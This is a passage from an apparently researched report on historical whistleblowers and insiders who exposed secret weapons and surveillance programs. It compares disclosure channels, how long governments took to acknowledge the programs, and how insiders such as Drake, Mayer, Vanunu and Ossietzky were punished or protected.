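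After the invasion, American investigators found that Curveball had lost his job in 1995, the year he said the project began. He had also been abroad in 1998, when he claimed to have witnessed the accident. The CIA finally questioned him in March 2004. He could not explain why satellite images showed a wall where he said the mobile laboratories drove in and out. Two foreign services had pointed out the wall in 2001, but analysts had suggested that Iraq might have put it up to deceive satellites. The agency withdrew his reports that May. Its investigators suspected that he had lied to get asylum. Curveball, whose real name is Rafid Ahmed Alwan, told *The Guardian* in 2011 that he had wanted to bring down Saddam's government.

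The commission blamed poor intelligence work and found no evidence that political pressure had changed analysts' judgments, though it was not asked to examine how politicians had used the intelligence. However, the Carnegie Endowment (2005) pointed to an account deep in the commission's report of how the CIA had moved two analysts out of their jobs for "causing waves" after they questioned Curveball's reliability. They were moved after the invasion, so this cannot explain the prewar errors, but it suggests that the agency did not welcome doubts about him.

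### Leverage, inspection and expectations

The United States could put strong pressure on Taiwan, its dependent ally, and Taiwan had equipment to give up. In 1995, UN sanctions gave Iraq a reason to persuade inspectors that it was cooperating. By 2003 Iraq faced the threat of invasion, which was stronger pressure than either, but the alleged laboratories did not exist, so Saddam could not surrender them. Pressure alone did not show whether an accusation was true, because a government with nothing to hand over could look much like one that was hiding something.

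Inspectors could help determine whether an insider was telling the truth. In Taiwan, American specialists could enter the buildings Chang knew about and dismantle what they found. UNSCOM could compare Kamel's statements with its own years of work in Iraq. But Curveball began talking after UN inspectors had left Iraq in 1998, so nobody could readily check his claims on the ground. Inspectors returned in November 2002 and had found no mobile laboratories by the time of the invasion.

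By then many American analysts were unlikely to accept an empty building as evidence. They had badly underestimated Iraq's nuclear program before the Gulf War and were determined not to do so again. The commission found that they had come to demand proof that Iraq did not have the weapons. One CIA memorandum said that "years of fruitless searches by UNSCOM indicate they are well hidden". This made it easy for them to accept Curveball's story and set aside Kamel's statement that the weapons were gone.

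Chang also told American officials something they already suspected, so his case does not show that they would have rejected a false report that fitted their suspicions. But the CIA had tested him with a lie detector, met him regularly for four years and obtained photographs of documents. British officers had questioned Pasechnik in person for months. American analysts had only another government's account of what Curveball had said. The commission doubted that such a broad conclusion should have rested on one source the United States had never been able to question, even if nobody had doubted him.

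## Did the channel of disclosure decide who was believed?

Curveball's claims reached Washington only secondhand, so American analysts could do little to check them. Other insiders chose recipients who could check more of their claims or who shared their findings more widely. The table compares six disclosure channels, with one main example of each.

| Channel | Main example | Who checks | Who learns the result | How fast | What the insider risks |
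|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newspaper interview | Vanunu, 1986 | Reporters and the experts they consult | Everyone | Weeks | Arrest, or abduction before the story appears |
| Newspaper given documents | Snowden, 2013 | Reporters, who compare the files and put them to officials | Everyone | Two days after the first meeting | Prosecution or exile |
| Foreign intelligence service | Pasechnik, 1989 | Officers who can compare the account with secret intelligence | A few officials; the public three years later | Hours for his identity, months for his account | A treason charge if caught; separation from family |
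| Campaign group | Nikitin, 1995 | The group's researchers, then readers and courts | Anyone who reads the report | 18 months | Arrest before publication |
| Official complaints office | NSA officials, 2002 | Investigators with security clearances | The accused agency and its overseers; the public almost nine years later | 27 months | Reprisals from the employer |
| Anonymous letter | Hans Ferdinand Mayer, 1939 | The recipient, who cannot ask questions | The recipient | Months or years | Little, unless someone traces the letter |

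Speed varies a lot within each channel. The *Baltimore Sun*, for example, needed only a day for its first story about Mirzayanov.

Many insiders also try more than one channel. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) found that half of the whistleblowers in its sample first reported to someone inside their organization, but at least 83 percent eventually went to someone outside it. In one of the best-documented examples, a group of NSA officials tried the official route a decade before Snowden.

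### The complaint about Trailblazer

Around 2000 the NSA was struggling to find useful intelligence in the growing volume of internet traffic. William Binney, an NSA mathematician, had developed a system called ThinThread with his colleagues Edward Loomis and Kirk Wiebe. According to emptywheel's *Thomas Drake*, ThinThread automatically encrypted data about Americans. The agency's leaders preferred Trailblazer, a much larger program that relied mainly on commercial technology and was not due to start operating until 2009.

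Binney, Loomis and Wiebe retired in October 2001. In September 2002, they and Diane Roark, who had worked for the House Intelligence Committee, wrote to the Pentagon's inspector general, alleging that the NSA had wasted money on Trailblazer and disregarded solutions to urgent problems. Thomas Drake, a senior executive still at the agency, did not formally sign the letter, according to Washingtonian's *Indictment Continues Obama Administration’s War on Leaks* (2011), but he cooperated with the audit that followed.

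For the Department of Defense Inspector General's audit, *Requirements for the TRAILBLAZER and THINTHREAD Systems* (2004), auditors had access that reporters lacked. From April 2003 to May 2004, they read classified contract papers and interviewed NSA staff and contractors. According to the audit, many of these people asked not to be identified because they feared reprisals from management.

The auditors largely supported the complaint. They found that the NSA was "inefficiently using resources" and might be developing a less capable system that would take longer and "cost significantly more", according to extracts in the Project On Government Oversight's *Inspector General’s Report Backs NSA Whistleblower’s Allegations of Waste*. The NSA's managers called parts of the draft wrong or misleading. They rejected two recommendations and partly accepted the others.

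Trailblazer had displaced Binney, Loomis and Wiebe's own system, so the NSA could dismiss them as disappointed inventors. But others had reached similar conclusions. In July 2001, a study ordered by the House Intelligence Committee found that Trailblazer was poorly run and too expensive. The NSA's own inspector general criticized one of the program's contracts in September 2004, partly over excessive labor rates. The agency abandoned Trailblazer in 2006, though it is not clear how much the complaint contributed.

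The inspector general's audit responded to a procurement complaint and confirmed a procurement problem, but it covered only the purchase of the two systems. After the attacks of September 2001, President George W. Bush had secretly authorized the NSA to collect some Americans' communications without warrants, and Binney believed the agency was using parts of ThinThread to do it. Jesselyn Radack, a lawyer who supported Drake, wrote on OpEdNews that the group had also raised domestic surveillance through internal channels, but the audit didn't address that concern.

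### The raids and Drake's prosecution

In December 2005 *The New York Times* revealed the warrantless program, and the FBI began looking for its sources. The people who had complained about Trailblazer became suspects. In July 2007 agents searched the homes of Binney, Wiebe, Loomis and Roark, and in November they searched Drake's. None of the five turned out to be a source for the newspaper. Thomas Tamm, a Justice Department lawyer, later said he had been one.

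Radack wrote that the four had believed their complaint was confidential. In 2016 John Crane, a former senior official in the inspector general's office, alleged that his colleagues had passed insiders' identities to the Justice Department and destroyed papers that might have helped Drake in court. If he was right, the inspector general's office put the insiders in danger.

Drake had also gone to the press. From 2006 he was in contact with Siobhan Gorman, a *Baltimore Sun* reporter who wrote about Trailblazer's failures. He admitted sending her hundreds of emails, including material he had copied from secret documents, but said he had left out anything classified. In April 2010 prosecutors charged him with ten felonies, which carried up to 35 years in prison. The charges included keeping national defense information without authorization, an offense under the Espionage Act, but not leaking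 it. According to the Project On Government Oversight, most of the Espionage Act charges concerned documents connected with his help to the inspector general.

The case fell apart just before the trial. The American Journalism Review reported that prosecutors backed off after the judge ruled that the government would have to disclose some of the allegedly classified documents. On 9 June 2011, according to The Nation's *Government Case Against Whistleblower Thomas Drake Collapses*, Drake accepted a deal and admitted only a misdemeanor, exceeding his authorized use of a government computer. At the sentencing on 15 July, Judge Richard Bennett called the government's conduct "unconscionable", referring to the four years between the search of Drake's home and the end of the case, according to Ifrah Law's *Judge Delivers Rebuke to Prosecutors in Sentencing NSA Official*.

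Drake received a year's probation. Outside the court he said the investigation and prosecution had left him "personally and professionally shattered", according to Democracy Now!'s *NSA Whistleblower Thomas Drake Sentenced to a Year of Probation* (2011). The public had first seen the audit only the month before, in a heavily censored version that the Project On Government Oversight obtained through a freedom of information request.

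*Another Word on Diane Roark and Intelligence Oversight*, by the Federation of American Scientists' secrecy analyst, says that Roark, Drake and the others did "exactly what they should have done" by going to the inspector general. That is right about the complaint, though Drake's later contact with a reporter is more debatable. The outcome is more discouraging for other insiders because the group used the official channel. The inspector general checked the claim well and found it substantially correct, but the finding stayed secret and did not protect the people who had complained.

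### Mark Klein's papers

Mark Klein, an AT&T technician in San Francisco, learned that equipment in the company's building was copying internet traffic and sending the copy to a locked room that only staff with NSA clearance could enter. When he retired in 2004, he kept technical papers describing the wiring. In January 2006, a month after the *New York Times* story, he took them to the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an online civil liberties group that was preparing to sue AT&T.

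J. Scott Marcus, a former adviser to the federal communications regulator, examined the papers at EFF's request and concluded that the equipment was capable of large-scale covert surveillance. AT&T asked the court to make EFF return the papers because they contained trade secrets, which implied that the papers were genuine. Klein also offered his story to the *Los Angeles Times*, which did not publish it, but other outlets published it that spring.

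Klein knew what went into the locked room but had not seen what the NSA did there. The government argued that the lawsuit would expose state secrets. In 2008, before any court had decided whether the surveillance was legal, Congress gave telephone companies immunity for helping the government. A judge dismissed the case the next year. The Federation of American Scientists quoted Klein's later complaint to *The New Yorker* that "the only people Obama has prosecuted are the whistle-blowers".

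The federal privacy board's 2014 report described how the NSA collected data from internet cables with companies' help, which supported the central part of Klein's account. By then, Snowden's documents had made the subject familiar.

### Why did Snowden have more effect?

Binney and his colleagues had complained mainly about waste, which was unlikely to alarm the public as much as surveillance. Klein's subject was closer to Snowden's, but his papers were wiring plans that an expert had to interpret. Any reader could understand the Verizon order, Snowden's first published document.

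An earlier newspaper story about the same phone records is a more useful comparison. In May 2006 *USA Today*, citing unnamed sources, reported that the NSA was collecting the call records of tens of millions of Americans with help from AT&T, Verizon and BellSouth. Verizon and BellSouth denied the report, and the paper later said it could not confirm that they had contracts to supply the NSA with records. In 2013 *The Guardian* published the court order for phone records, and officials quickly confirmed the program. Both stories appeared in newspapers, so the document probably made much of the difference.

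The order also gave the American Civil Liberties Union a basis for suing. Snowden had supplied enough material for months of more stories, whereas Klein's papers concerned one company's equipment. Timing also helped Snowden. Clapper had made his denial to Congress only three months earlier, and reporters and campaigners had learned enough from the stories of 2005 and 2006 to recognize what they were reading.

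### An anonymous letter from Oslo

Mayer ran the communications research laboratory of Siemens, the German electrical company, and learned a good deal about military electronics through his job and contacts. After Germany invaded Poland in September 1939, he decided to tell the British what he knew. *Der Oslo-Report* (2021), a German book about the case, quotes him as explaining that "a beast like Hitler" should not win the war. He was briefly a spy by the definitions used here, though he had no handler.

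On 1 and 2 November, during a business trip to Norway, Mayer typed his information on a typewriter borrowed from his hotel in Oslo. He first wrote anonymously to the British naval attaché, proposing that the BBC open its German news one evening with "Hullo, hier ist London" if London wanted a report on German technical developments. The signal let Mayer confirm, without giving an address, that someone had taken his offer seriously. The BBC changed its greeting, and a package arrived containing seven typed pages and a small electronic tube for an experimental fuse meant to set off a shell as it passed near an aircraft.

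Reginald Victor Jones was a young physicist who had joined air intelligence that September to look for new German weapons. In *Who was the Oslo person?*, he recalled that the head of MI6's air section brought him the package with the words "Here is a present for you!"

The report covered bombers, torpedoes, rockets, radar and fuses. Officials argued that one man could not know so much unless German intelligence had briefed him to deceive them, according to *Chapter XXII* of a British official war history. The British army, navy and air force kept secrets from one another, and the Admiralty, which thought the report too good to be true, assumed that the German services did the same. But a large electrical company might work for all three services, and its research director could learn about projects that their officers kept from one another. Mayer held such a post, which would have been the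 best answer to the objection, but officials did not know this because he wrote anonymously.

It was also a bad time to be an unknown source. On 19 September Hitler had given a speech that was mistranslated as a threat to use a secret weapon. In his 1947 lecture, reprinted as the CIA's *Scientific Intelligence*, Jones recalled that many people then came forward with information, much of it useless.

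### How Jones tested the report

Jones could not question the author, so he relied on the report's contents and on later events. He knew enough physics to see that the electronics made sense, but a clever deception would also make sense. In July 1940 he set out two possibilities. Either the Germans had planted the report to make their technology look as advanced as Britain's, or the author was a genuine opponent of the regime. He favored the second because the report had been generally accurate so far, the author had given away a real fuse component, and nobody had tried to exploit the contact since.

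A better test came when the report helped Jones anticipate a German system. Mayer had described a way to measure an aircraft's distance from its base. A ground station sent out a radio signal, the aircraft sent it back, and the delay showed the distance. When Jones heard of a new German bombing aid called the Y Apparatus, he guessed that it used this method. The British prepared to jam it several months in advance, and succeeded on the first night the Germans relied on it to mark targets.

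Later writers sometimes credit the report with revealing the radio beams that guided German bombers during the Battle of Britain. Jones said in 1947 that it had not mentioned beams. He had found the first beam system, Knickebein, from other evidence, and an aircraft confirmed it in June 1940. The flight was nearly cancelled because an expert on radio waves had insisted that such a beam could not reach England. Jones concluded that intelligence officers should check an expert's opinion as they would any other source.

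Other parts of the report proved right as the war went on. Germany did have the two kinds of radar that Mayer described. British aircraft photographed one in February 1941, and raiders took apart a set of the other on the French coast a year later. Germany was also developing glider bombs and large rockets, and had an important test site at Peenemünde, on the Baltic. The RAF first bombed it in August 1943, after other sources had pointed to it too.

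Mayer made some large mistakes. He wrote that Germany was probably building 5,000 Junkers 88 bombers a month, when it built only about 15,000 in the whole war. He expected an aircraft carrier named *Franken* to be ready by April 1940. Germany's carrier was the *Graf Zeppelin*, which it never finished. Mayer may have confused the carrier with a tanker called *Franken* in the same shipyard. He gave the big rocket a diameter of 80 centimeters, about half that of the later V-2, and did not mention its liquid fuel. A specialist told Jones that the supposed military code numbers for two projects were internal Siemens labels.

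These mistakes fit an author who knew electronics from his work and had picked up the rest secondhand, but in 1939 a hoax would have explained them just as easily. Jones later called the report probably the best single one from any source during the war, though he acknowledged that decoded messages, aerial photographs and resistance networks had contributed more overall.

Mayer had asked a Danish colleague to pass letters between him and a friend in England so that he could answer questions, but Germany invaded Denmark in April 1940 and cut off the route. The Gestapo arrested him in 1943 for other political offenses and held him in concentration camps, including Dachau, until the end of the war. The Gestapo never found out about the report. Jones met him in 1955 and established that he was the author, but did not publish his name until 1989, nine years after Mayer's death.

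Recent sources have not always managed to stay anonymous. Only four of the 30 whistleblowers Beri and Baker studied sought anonymity, and two of them lost it. Since the sample came from lists of famous cases, it probably misses many people who stayed anonymous.

### How much was due to the channel?

Jones and the Admiralty read the same anonymous report and reached opposite conclusions, so the channel alone cannot explain who believed it. What they already suspected probably mattered. Jones's search of old files for signs of new weapons had led him to take gliding bombs, pilotless aircraft and rockets seriously, and the report fitted what he was looking for. Curveball's false story also fitted what American analysts suspected, so matching earlier suspicions helps an insider to be believed whether or not the claim is true.

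In most cases, documents or objects such as Vanunu's photographs and Mayer's tube helped people believe the disclosure. Documents mattered most for Snowden, who had little rank to rely on. Rank mattered more for Pasechnik, whose evidence came largely from memory. Mirzayanov had no photographs, but his arrest made him more credible. Bellona could point to published books.

The channel of disclosure seems to have had less influence on whether insiders were believed than on what happened afterward. The inspector general accepted much of the complaint about Trailblazer, but the NSA could dispute the findings in private. British intelligence believed Pasechnik, and ministers then decided what to tell Moscow and when to tell the public. Newspapers had less power to make a government act, but they could stop it from keeping the matter secret.

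This judgment rests on a handful of cases, in which the effects of channel, documents, rank, timing and prior suspicion cannot be separated. The insiders also chose their channels partly because of the evidence they had. A person with a court order can go to a newspaper with some confidence, while someone with only a memory may need an intelligence service willing to spend months asking questions. Failed disclosures are harder to count. If other German scientists wrote to British embassies in 1939 and an official threw their letters away, historians have no report to compare with Mayer's.

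## How long did governments take to admit what insiders had revealed?

Governments varied widely in how quickly they confirmed published stories. The US government confirmed the NSA's phone records program about a day after *The Guardian* revealed it, but Israel has not acknowledged its nuclear weapons in the 40 years since Vanunu's story appeared.

Comparing these delays requires five dates for each case. The program starts when the state decides on it or begins building it. The first insider disclosure comes when an insider first tells an outsider, and first publication comes when the press first reports what the insider revealed. Independent corroboration comes when later evidence from another source first supports the insider's account. Official acknowledgment comes when the responsible government first makes a public admission.

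| Program | Start | First insider disclosure | First publication | Independent corroboration | Official acknowledgment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Israeli nuclear weapons | 1958 | By September 1986 | October 1986 | October 1986 | None by December 2026 |
| Soviet biological weapons | 1973 | October 1989 | By January 1993 | January 1991 | May 1992 |
| Novichok | About 1975 | October 1991 | October 1991 | October 1992 | No formal admission by December 2026 |
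| NSA phone records | Late 2001 | By 3 June 2013 | 5 June 2013 | 6 June 2013 | 6 June 2013 |
| Taiwanese nuclear weapons | 1966 | 1984 | March 1988 | 1988 | Date not established |
| Iraqi biological weapons | Early 1970s | August 1995 | Early 2003 | August 1995 | August 1995 |

The concealment period runs from the start to the first insider disclosure, and the acknowledgment lag runs from that disclosure to the admission.

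| Program | Concealment period | Acknowledgment lag |
|---|---|---|
| Israeli nuclear weapons | 28 years | More than 40 years, still running |
| Soviet biological weapons | 16 years | 2 years 7 months |
| Novichok | About 16 years | More than 35 years, still running |
| NSA phone records | About 11½ years | 3 days (1 day after publication) |
| Taiwanese nuclear weapons | 18 years | Unknown |
| Iraqi biological weapons | More than 20 years | Within weeks |

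### How firm are the dates?

The start dates are the least certain. NewsNation's *As it attacks Iran’s nuclear program, Israel maintains ambiguity about its own* says that the Dimona center opened in 1958. But Egypt Independent's *60 years of denial about Israel’s nuclear weapons program* (2026), a reprinted CNN article, says the site was still under construction in early 1960, when American diplomats flew over it in an Israeli helicopter and their Finance Ministry escort told them it was a textile factory. So construction probably began in 1958. The start date for Novichok is even less certain. Vladimir Uglev, who created some of the agents, joined the Shikhany branch in 1975, but the work may have started before he arrived.

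The concealment period for the Soviet biological weapons program depends heavily on the start date. The table uses 1973, when Moscow founded Biopreparat, because the treaty banning such weapons dates from 1972. However, the Soviet military had begun work in 1928, and a Russian deputy foreign minister later dated the banned activities from 1946. Counting from those years would give 61 and 43 years instead of 16.

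The concealment period measures how long it took an insider to talk, which can be much longer than the program stayed secret. American intelligence worked out what Dimona was within months of the helicopter flight, about 26 years before Vanunu spoke. An earlier insider may also have talked without any public record of it. Members of Taiwan's elite had passed information to the Americans, possibly before Chang Hsien-yi's regular meetings with the CIA began in 1984.

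The table's NSA figures are based on Snowden's disclosure because his position is known. The government admitted the program three days after that disclosure, but seven years after *USA Today* reported on it in May 2006. If the newspaper's unnamed sources were insiders, the longer delay is the correct one, and the concealment period was only about four and a half years.

### What counts as an admission?

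Only public statements count here, which rules out Yeltsin's private remark to President Bush in February 1992 and the 1994 talks in which Russian officials reportedly acknowledged the Novichok work to the Americans.

Even public acts can be hard to classify, because one part of a government may concede what another denies. The Russian Security Ministry arrested Mirzayanov in October 1992 for revealing state secrets about chemical weapons, but in 2018 the Foreign Ministry said that Novichok did not exist. If the arrest counts as an admission, the lag was one year. The table excludes it because an arrest only implies that the secret is real. This strict rule understates what Russian officials said publicly, since generals were defending the legality of chemical weapons research in the press in October 1992.

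Governments can also retract an admission. Yeltsin confessed to Russian work on biological weapons in a newspaper interview in May 1992. Later that year, The Independent's *Russia broke germ weapons ban* reported that officials of the Foreign and Defense Ministries had admitted violating the treaty. Deputy Foreign Minister Grigory Berdennikov said the banned work had continued until March 1992. But by 2012 Russia was again denying that the Soviet Union had ever had an offensive program.

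Going by Russia's later position would suggest that it had been denying Pasechnik's account for 37 years. It is better to measure the lag to Russia's first admission, since other governments can keep quoting it. But a table with one date per country can't show that Russia changed its story.

Iraq admitted its program in stages. According to *UK Iraq strategy 1990 to 2000*, from Britain's official Iraq Inquiry, Baghdad acknowledged in November 1995 that it had bought certain equipment specifically for banned work. That July, it had strongly protested when inspectors had the same equipment destroyed or made harmless. The table dates Iraq's admission to August, when it admitted putting biological agents into weapons. On 1 July it had admitted producing the agents, but that was five weeks before Hussein Kamel fled, so using that date would make the lag negative.

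Israeli leaders have come close to an admission. In December 2006, Prime Minister Ehud Olmert included Israel in a list of nuclear-armed countries during a German television interview. Egypt Independent noted that Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu spoke in July 2026 of a "textile factory" meeting with the head of the country's atomic energy commission. Neither remark changed the policy. The Jerusalem Post's *Israel's nuclear arsenal in focus amid questions over Dimona construction* stated on 25 November 2026 that Israel had never officially confirmed or denied having nuclear weapons.

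Statements by people outside the responsible government don't count as admissions either. Secretary of State Marco Rubio told a congressional hearing in June 2026 that most of the world believes Israel has nuclear weapons, but he does not speak for Israel. Statements by legislators are harder to classify. beSpacific's *Database of Domestic Calls Compiled by NSA Without Complete Telecom Cooperation* quotes a report that members of both congressional intelligence committees had confirmed the phone records database after the 2006 story. They belonged to the American state but could not speak for the administration, which had confirmed nothing.

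### Why unfinished cases matter

Israel has not acknowledged its nuclear weapons after more than 40 years, and Russia has not acknowledged Novichok after 35. Statisticians call such cases "censored" because the event they are waiting for has not happened when they stop counting. We know only the minimum delay, and either government may never admit what insiders revealed.

Leaving out cases that have no end date yet would make governments seem far quicker to admit the truth than they are. The three completed delays, for Soviet biological weapons, NSA phone records and Iraq, average about eleven months. Adding Israel's delay, the longest at 40 years so far, raises the average to nearly 11 years, and adding Novichok raises it to between 15 and 16. Both higher averages are minimums and will keep rising while the silence continues.

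The median is less sensitive to this problem. It is 2 years 7 months across the five programs with known or running lags, and later admissions by Israel and Russia would not change it, because both have already taken longer than that. But with so few cases, one different decision about how to measure a lag can still change the median. Measuring the NSA's lag from the *USA Today* story would raise it to seven years.

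Taiwan's government may have formally admitted to its program, but this report does not establish when. The missing date is therefore not evidence that Taiwan has stayed silent to this day, and its lag may not have been typical of the others. Taiwan shut down its reactor within about two months of Chang's arrival in the United States, so a government can evidently end a program without first admitting to it in public.

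### South Africa and the programs nobody exposed

The table includes only programs that insiders revealed, so it cannot show how likely a secret program is to be revealed. That likelihood matters to anyone designing a treaty that relies on insiders, including one on AI, but calculating it would require a count of all secret programs, including those still secret.

South Africa's nuclear weapons program shows how a program can be left out of such a table. In *Speech by South African President F.W. De Klerk to a Joint Session*, De Klerk (1993) told parliament on 24 March 1993 that the country had decided in 1974 to develop a small nuclear deterrent. It planned seven devices and completed six. The state arms company Armscor ran the program, and only ministers who needed to know about it were told. After becoming president in 1989, De Klerk had the weapons dismantled, and South Africa joined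 the Non-Proliferation Treaty in July 1991.

South Africa's nuclear weapons program stayed officially secret for about 19 years, and apparently no insider publicly exposed the bombs in that time. Foreign governments did suspect the program. A Soviet satellite detected the planned test site in the Kalahari desert on 30 July 1977, according to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *South Africa’s Nuclear Weapons Program*. An insider may have secretly told a foreign intelligence service, but the table would not include a disclosure that never became public.

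De Klerk might never have disclosed the weapons. South African History Online states that the government dismantled them in secret and at first hoped never to admit they had existed. The treaty did not require new members to describe past programs. An independent auditor had overseen the destruction of the hardware and design information, and in September 1992 the IAEA reported finding nothing to suggest that South Africa's inventory of nuclear material was incomplete. A researcher compiling a table like this one in 1992 could not have known to include South Africa.

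The track record of inspections has the same gap. Baker found that the strongest system for verifying the Non-Proliferation Treaty had "zero known major failures", but that count can't include violations that the inspectors and everyone else missed.

Someone could also make the opposite error and record a truthful denial as a refusal to confess. That would have happened with Iraq's denial in 2002 if the table had included the laboratories Curveball invented.

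### What shortened the wait?

The obvious explanation for the NSA's quick confirmation in 2013 is that the leak included documents. When *USA Today* published its story in 2006 without a document, President George W. Bush neither confirmed nor denied it, according to ABC News' *Government Monitoring About 200 Million Americans' Calls* (2006). The NSA said it would be "irresponsible to comment". In 2013 officials faced a published court order. James Clapper, whose office oversees the US intelligence agencies, complained in ODNI's *DNI Statement on Recent Unauthorized Disclosures of Classified Information* (2013) that the leak of one order "without any context" had misled people.

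But the program's legal position had also changed. Medine (2014) told Congress in *Statement of David Medine, Chairman, Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board* that the NSA had at first collected the records on the president's authority alone. The secret surveillance court first approved the phone program on 24 May 2006, about two weeks after the *USA Today* story. By 2013 Clapper could say that all three branches of government had authorized it. The document probably made silence pointless, and the court's approval made an admission less damaging. Strong evidence is clearly not enough by itself, since Vanunu's photographs did not have the same effect on Israel.

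A change of government helped in Moscow and Pretoria. Eduard Shevardnadze denied the Soviet biological program in 1990, and Yeltsin admitted it less than two years later. De Klerk also inherited a program from earlier leaders. Leaders can more easily confess to something a predecessor began, especially after ordering an end to it. Yeltsin's government was much less open about Novichok, perhaps partly because Mirzayanov had alleged that the tests continued under Yeltsin in early 1992. But this doesn't fully explain the difference, since banned biological work also continued into 1992 and Russian officials admitted it anyway.

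Foreign pressure had mixed results. After the joint British and American protest of May 1990, Hoffman recorded, President Bush also raised the matter privately with Gorbachev at Camp David that June. Shevardnadze still denied the program that summer. Long negotiations led to the visits of January 1991, but no one publicly admitted the program until Yeltsin did in 1992. Israel has faced less pressure. Rostampour (2026), in *Democratic Lawmakers Challenge U.S. Policy on Israeli Nuclear Weapons*, reported that thirty Democratic members of the House asked the Trump administration in May for information about the arsenal, and called this a rare challenge to a policy dating from 1969. An admission could still bring American sanctions on Israel.

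Pressure seems to have worked better when inspectors were already in the country. Iraq admitted producing biological agents after UN inspectors confronted it with evidence about its purchases. Kamel's flight then led Iraq to reveal much more. UNSCOM's chronology records that Iraq handed over a large quantity of documents found on a chicken farm, where Kamel had supposedly hidden them. UNSCOM considered his departure so important that it later divided its entire disarmament work into the periods before and after it.

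South Africa had been in the treaty for 20 months when de Klerk gave the speech admitting that it had built nuclear bombs. Inspections had not uncovered them, but joining the treaty had prompted questions about the country's past. De Klerk complained that foreign governments and the press kept accusing South Africa of hiding enriched uranium, and that this was harming its plans to export nuclear technology. Iraq's cheating had also made people doubt that the IAEA could catch a hidden program. The CIA's *South Africa* (1993), written the day after the speech, concluded that de Klerk wanted to end the scrutiny.

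Both governments had a strong reason to satisfy the inspectors. Iraq wanted relief from UN sanctions, and South Africa wanted trade and normal relations after years of isolation. Israel has no comparable reason to open Dimona, and no treaty requires it to.

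## What punishment or protection did insiders receive?

Whether a government admits to a secret program is a poor predictor of how it will treat the insider who exposed it. The United States confirmed Snowden's first story within a day and still charged him under the Espionage Act. Russia dropped its case against Mirzayanov, though it has never formally admitted the Novichok program.

| Insider | Outcome | Could the state reach them? | Foreign protector | Court result |
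|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vanunu | 18 years in prison, then restrictions | Yes, by abducting him | None | Convicted |
| Pasechnik | Resettled | No | Britain | No trial |
| Alibek | Resettled | No | United States | No trial |
| Chang | Resettled | No | United States | No trial; warrant expired |
| Mirzayanov | About 40 days in jail; later emigrated | Yes | None, but Western governments pressed for his release | Case dropped |
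| Nikitin | Ten months in detention | Yes | None, but Western donors had an interest in his case | Acquitted |
| Kamel | Killed | Yes, once he went home | Jordan, until he left | No trial |
| Drake | A year's probation | Yes | None | Pleaded guilty to a misdemeanor |
| Snowden | Exile | No | Russia | Charged, not tried |

### Distance, protectors and courts

The only insiders who avoided arrest altogether left the country and had a government willing to keep them. Being abroad was not enough to protect Vanunu, whom Mossad lured from London to Rome. Kamel was safe in Jordan until he believed a promise of pardon and returned to Iraq. Resettlement can still be dangerous, as the poisoning of the former spy Sergei Skripal in England showed.

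Governments mostly protected people who had something they wanted. Britain wanted Pasechnik's knowledge of Biopreparat, and the United States wanted what Alibek and Chang knew. Vanunu had revealed the secrets of Israel, which neither country wanted to embarrass, and neither helped him. Russia's reasons for sheltering Snowden are less clear, but his presence was awkward for the United States and did Russia little harm. An insider can therefore expect more help from a government for exposing its rival than for exposing its ally, even if the disclosure about the ally matters more.

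Independent courts helped Nikitin, whose judges enforced the constitution against the security service. Israel's courts are also independent, but they convicted Vanunu and have upheld the restrictions on him ever since. Judges can protect an insider only if the law gives them grounds, and in a German case from 1931 it did not.

### The *Weltbühne* trial

After the First World War, the Treaty of Versailles banned Germany from having a military or naval air force. On 12 March 1929 *Die Weltbühne*, a left-wing Berlin weekly, published a pseudonymous article on German aviation by Walter Kreiser, an aircraft designer and journalist. Most of it was about civil aviation, but the last page and a half described two units that the armed forces had disguised as civilian ones.

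The German Federal Court of Justice later summarized in BGH (1992) the article, which described two units. One, on the coast, nominally belonged to the airline Lufthansa but was really part of the navy. The other, at a Berlin airfield, had been called "Department M". According to Kreiser, the defense ministry moved it across the airfield and renamed it to avoid admitting to an inquisitive member of parliament that M also stood for "military". Each unit had thirty to forty aircraft, not all of which were always in Germany. The army was secretly cooperating with the Soviet Union at the time.

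Kreiser is not known to have worked in the program, and the magazine's editor, Carl von Ossietzky, certainly did not. Neither was strictly an insider, but the rule the court applied to them would also have covered insiders.

The government hesitated for two years over whether to prosecute. If it ignored the article, more details might leak, but a prosecution would imply that the article was true. The foreign ministry also feared that a trial would weaken Germany's position at a coming disarmament conference. The ministries agreed on a compromise in the spring of 1931. The Reichsgericht, Germany's highest court, tried the case in closed session that November and refused to hear any of the 19 defense witnesses. Experts from the defense and transport ministries testified that the information was accurate and should have stayed secret.

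On 23 November 1931 the court sentenced both men to 18 months in prison under a 1914 espionage law. Kreiser fled to France, but Ossietzky stayed and entered prison on 10 May 1932, explaining that he would be "most inconvenient when incarcerated". An amnesty freed him that December, after 227 days.

The defense could not rely on the secret air units' breach of a treaty. The judges ruled that nobody had a right to denounce breaches of international law in public. They held that citizens owed loyalty to their own country and could seek to have the law enforced only through its own authorities. The court also treated the breach as a reason for secrecy, because the accusation that Germany was violating the treaty could cause trouble abroad. Yet the article had suggested that going through the authorities would achieve little, since a member of parliament had already asked questions and the ministry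 had responded by changing the unit's name.

Some German legal scholars of the time, including the former justice minister Gustav Radbruch, disagreed with these rulings. German law also prohibited building military aircraft, but the maximum penalty was three months in prison, a sixth of Ossietzky's sentence for writing about the program.

The Nazis arrested Ossietzky on 28 February 1933, the night after the Reichstag fire, and sent him to a concentration camp. He received the 1935 Nobel Peace Prize while a prisoner. Opponents of the award pointed out that he had been convicted of treason. He died in a Berlin clinic on 4 May 1938 from the effects of his imprisonment.

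Ossietzky's daughter later asked the courts to reopen the case and acquit him. A Berlin court refused in 1991, and the Federal Court of Justice rejected her appeal on 3 December 1992. German law allowed courts to reopen a case for new facts or evidence, but not because the original judges had misapplied the law, however badly. The Federal Court of Justice wanted proof that foreign governments had known the exact facts on which the conviction rested. Two historians argued that the French army had already known about the secret rearmament, but the only relevant French intelligence report they could point to was dated 18 March 1929, six days after the article came out.

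The 1992 judges said the procedure did not let them review the rule against exposing treaty breaches, so they did not endorse it. But they added that the rule was not completely untenable by the standards of 1931. This helped them reject the daughter's claim that the original judges had deliberately perverted the law, and the conviction still stands.

### What American law allows

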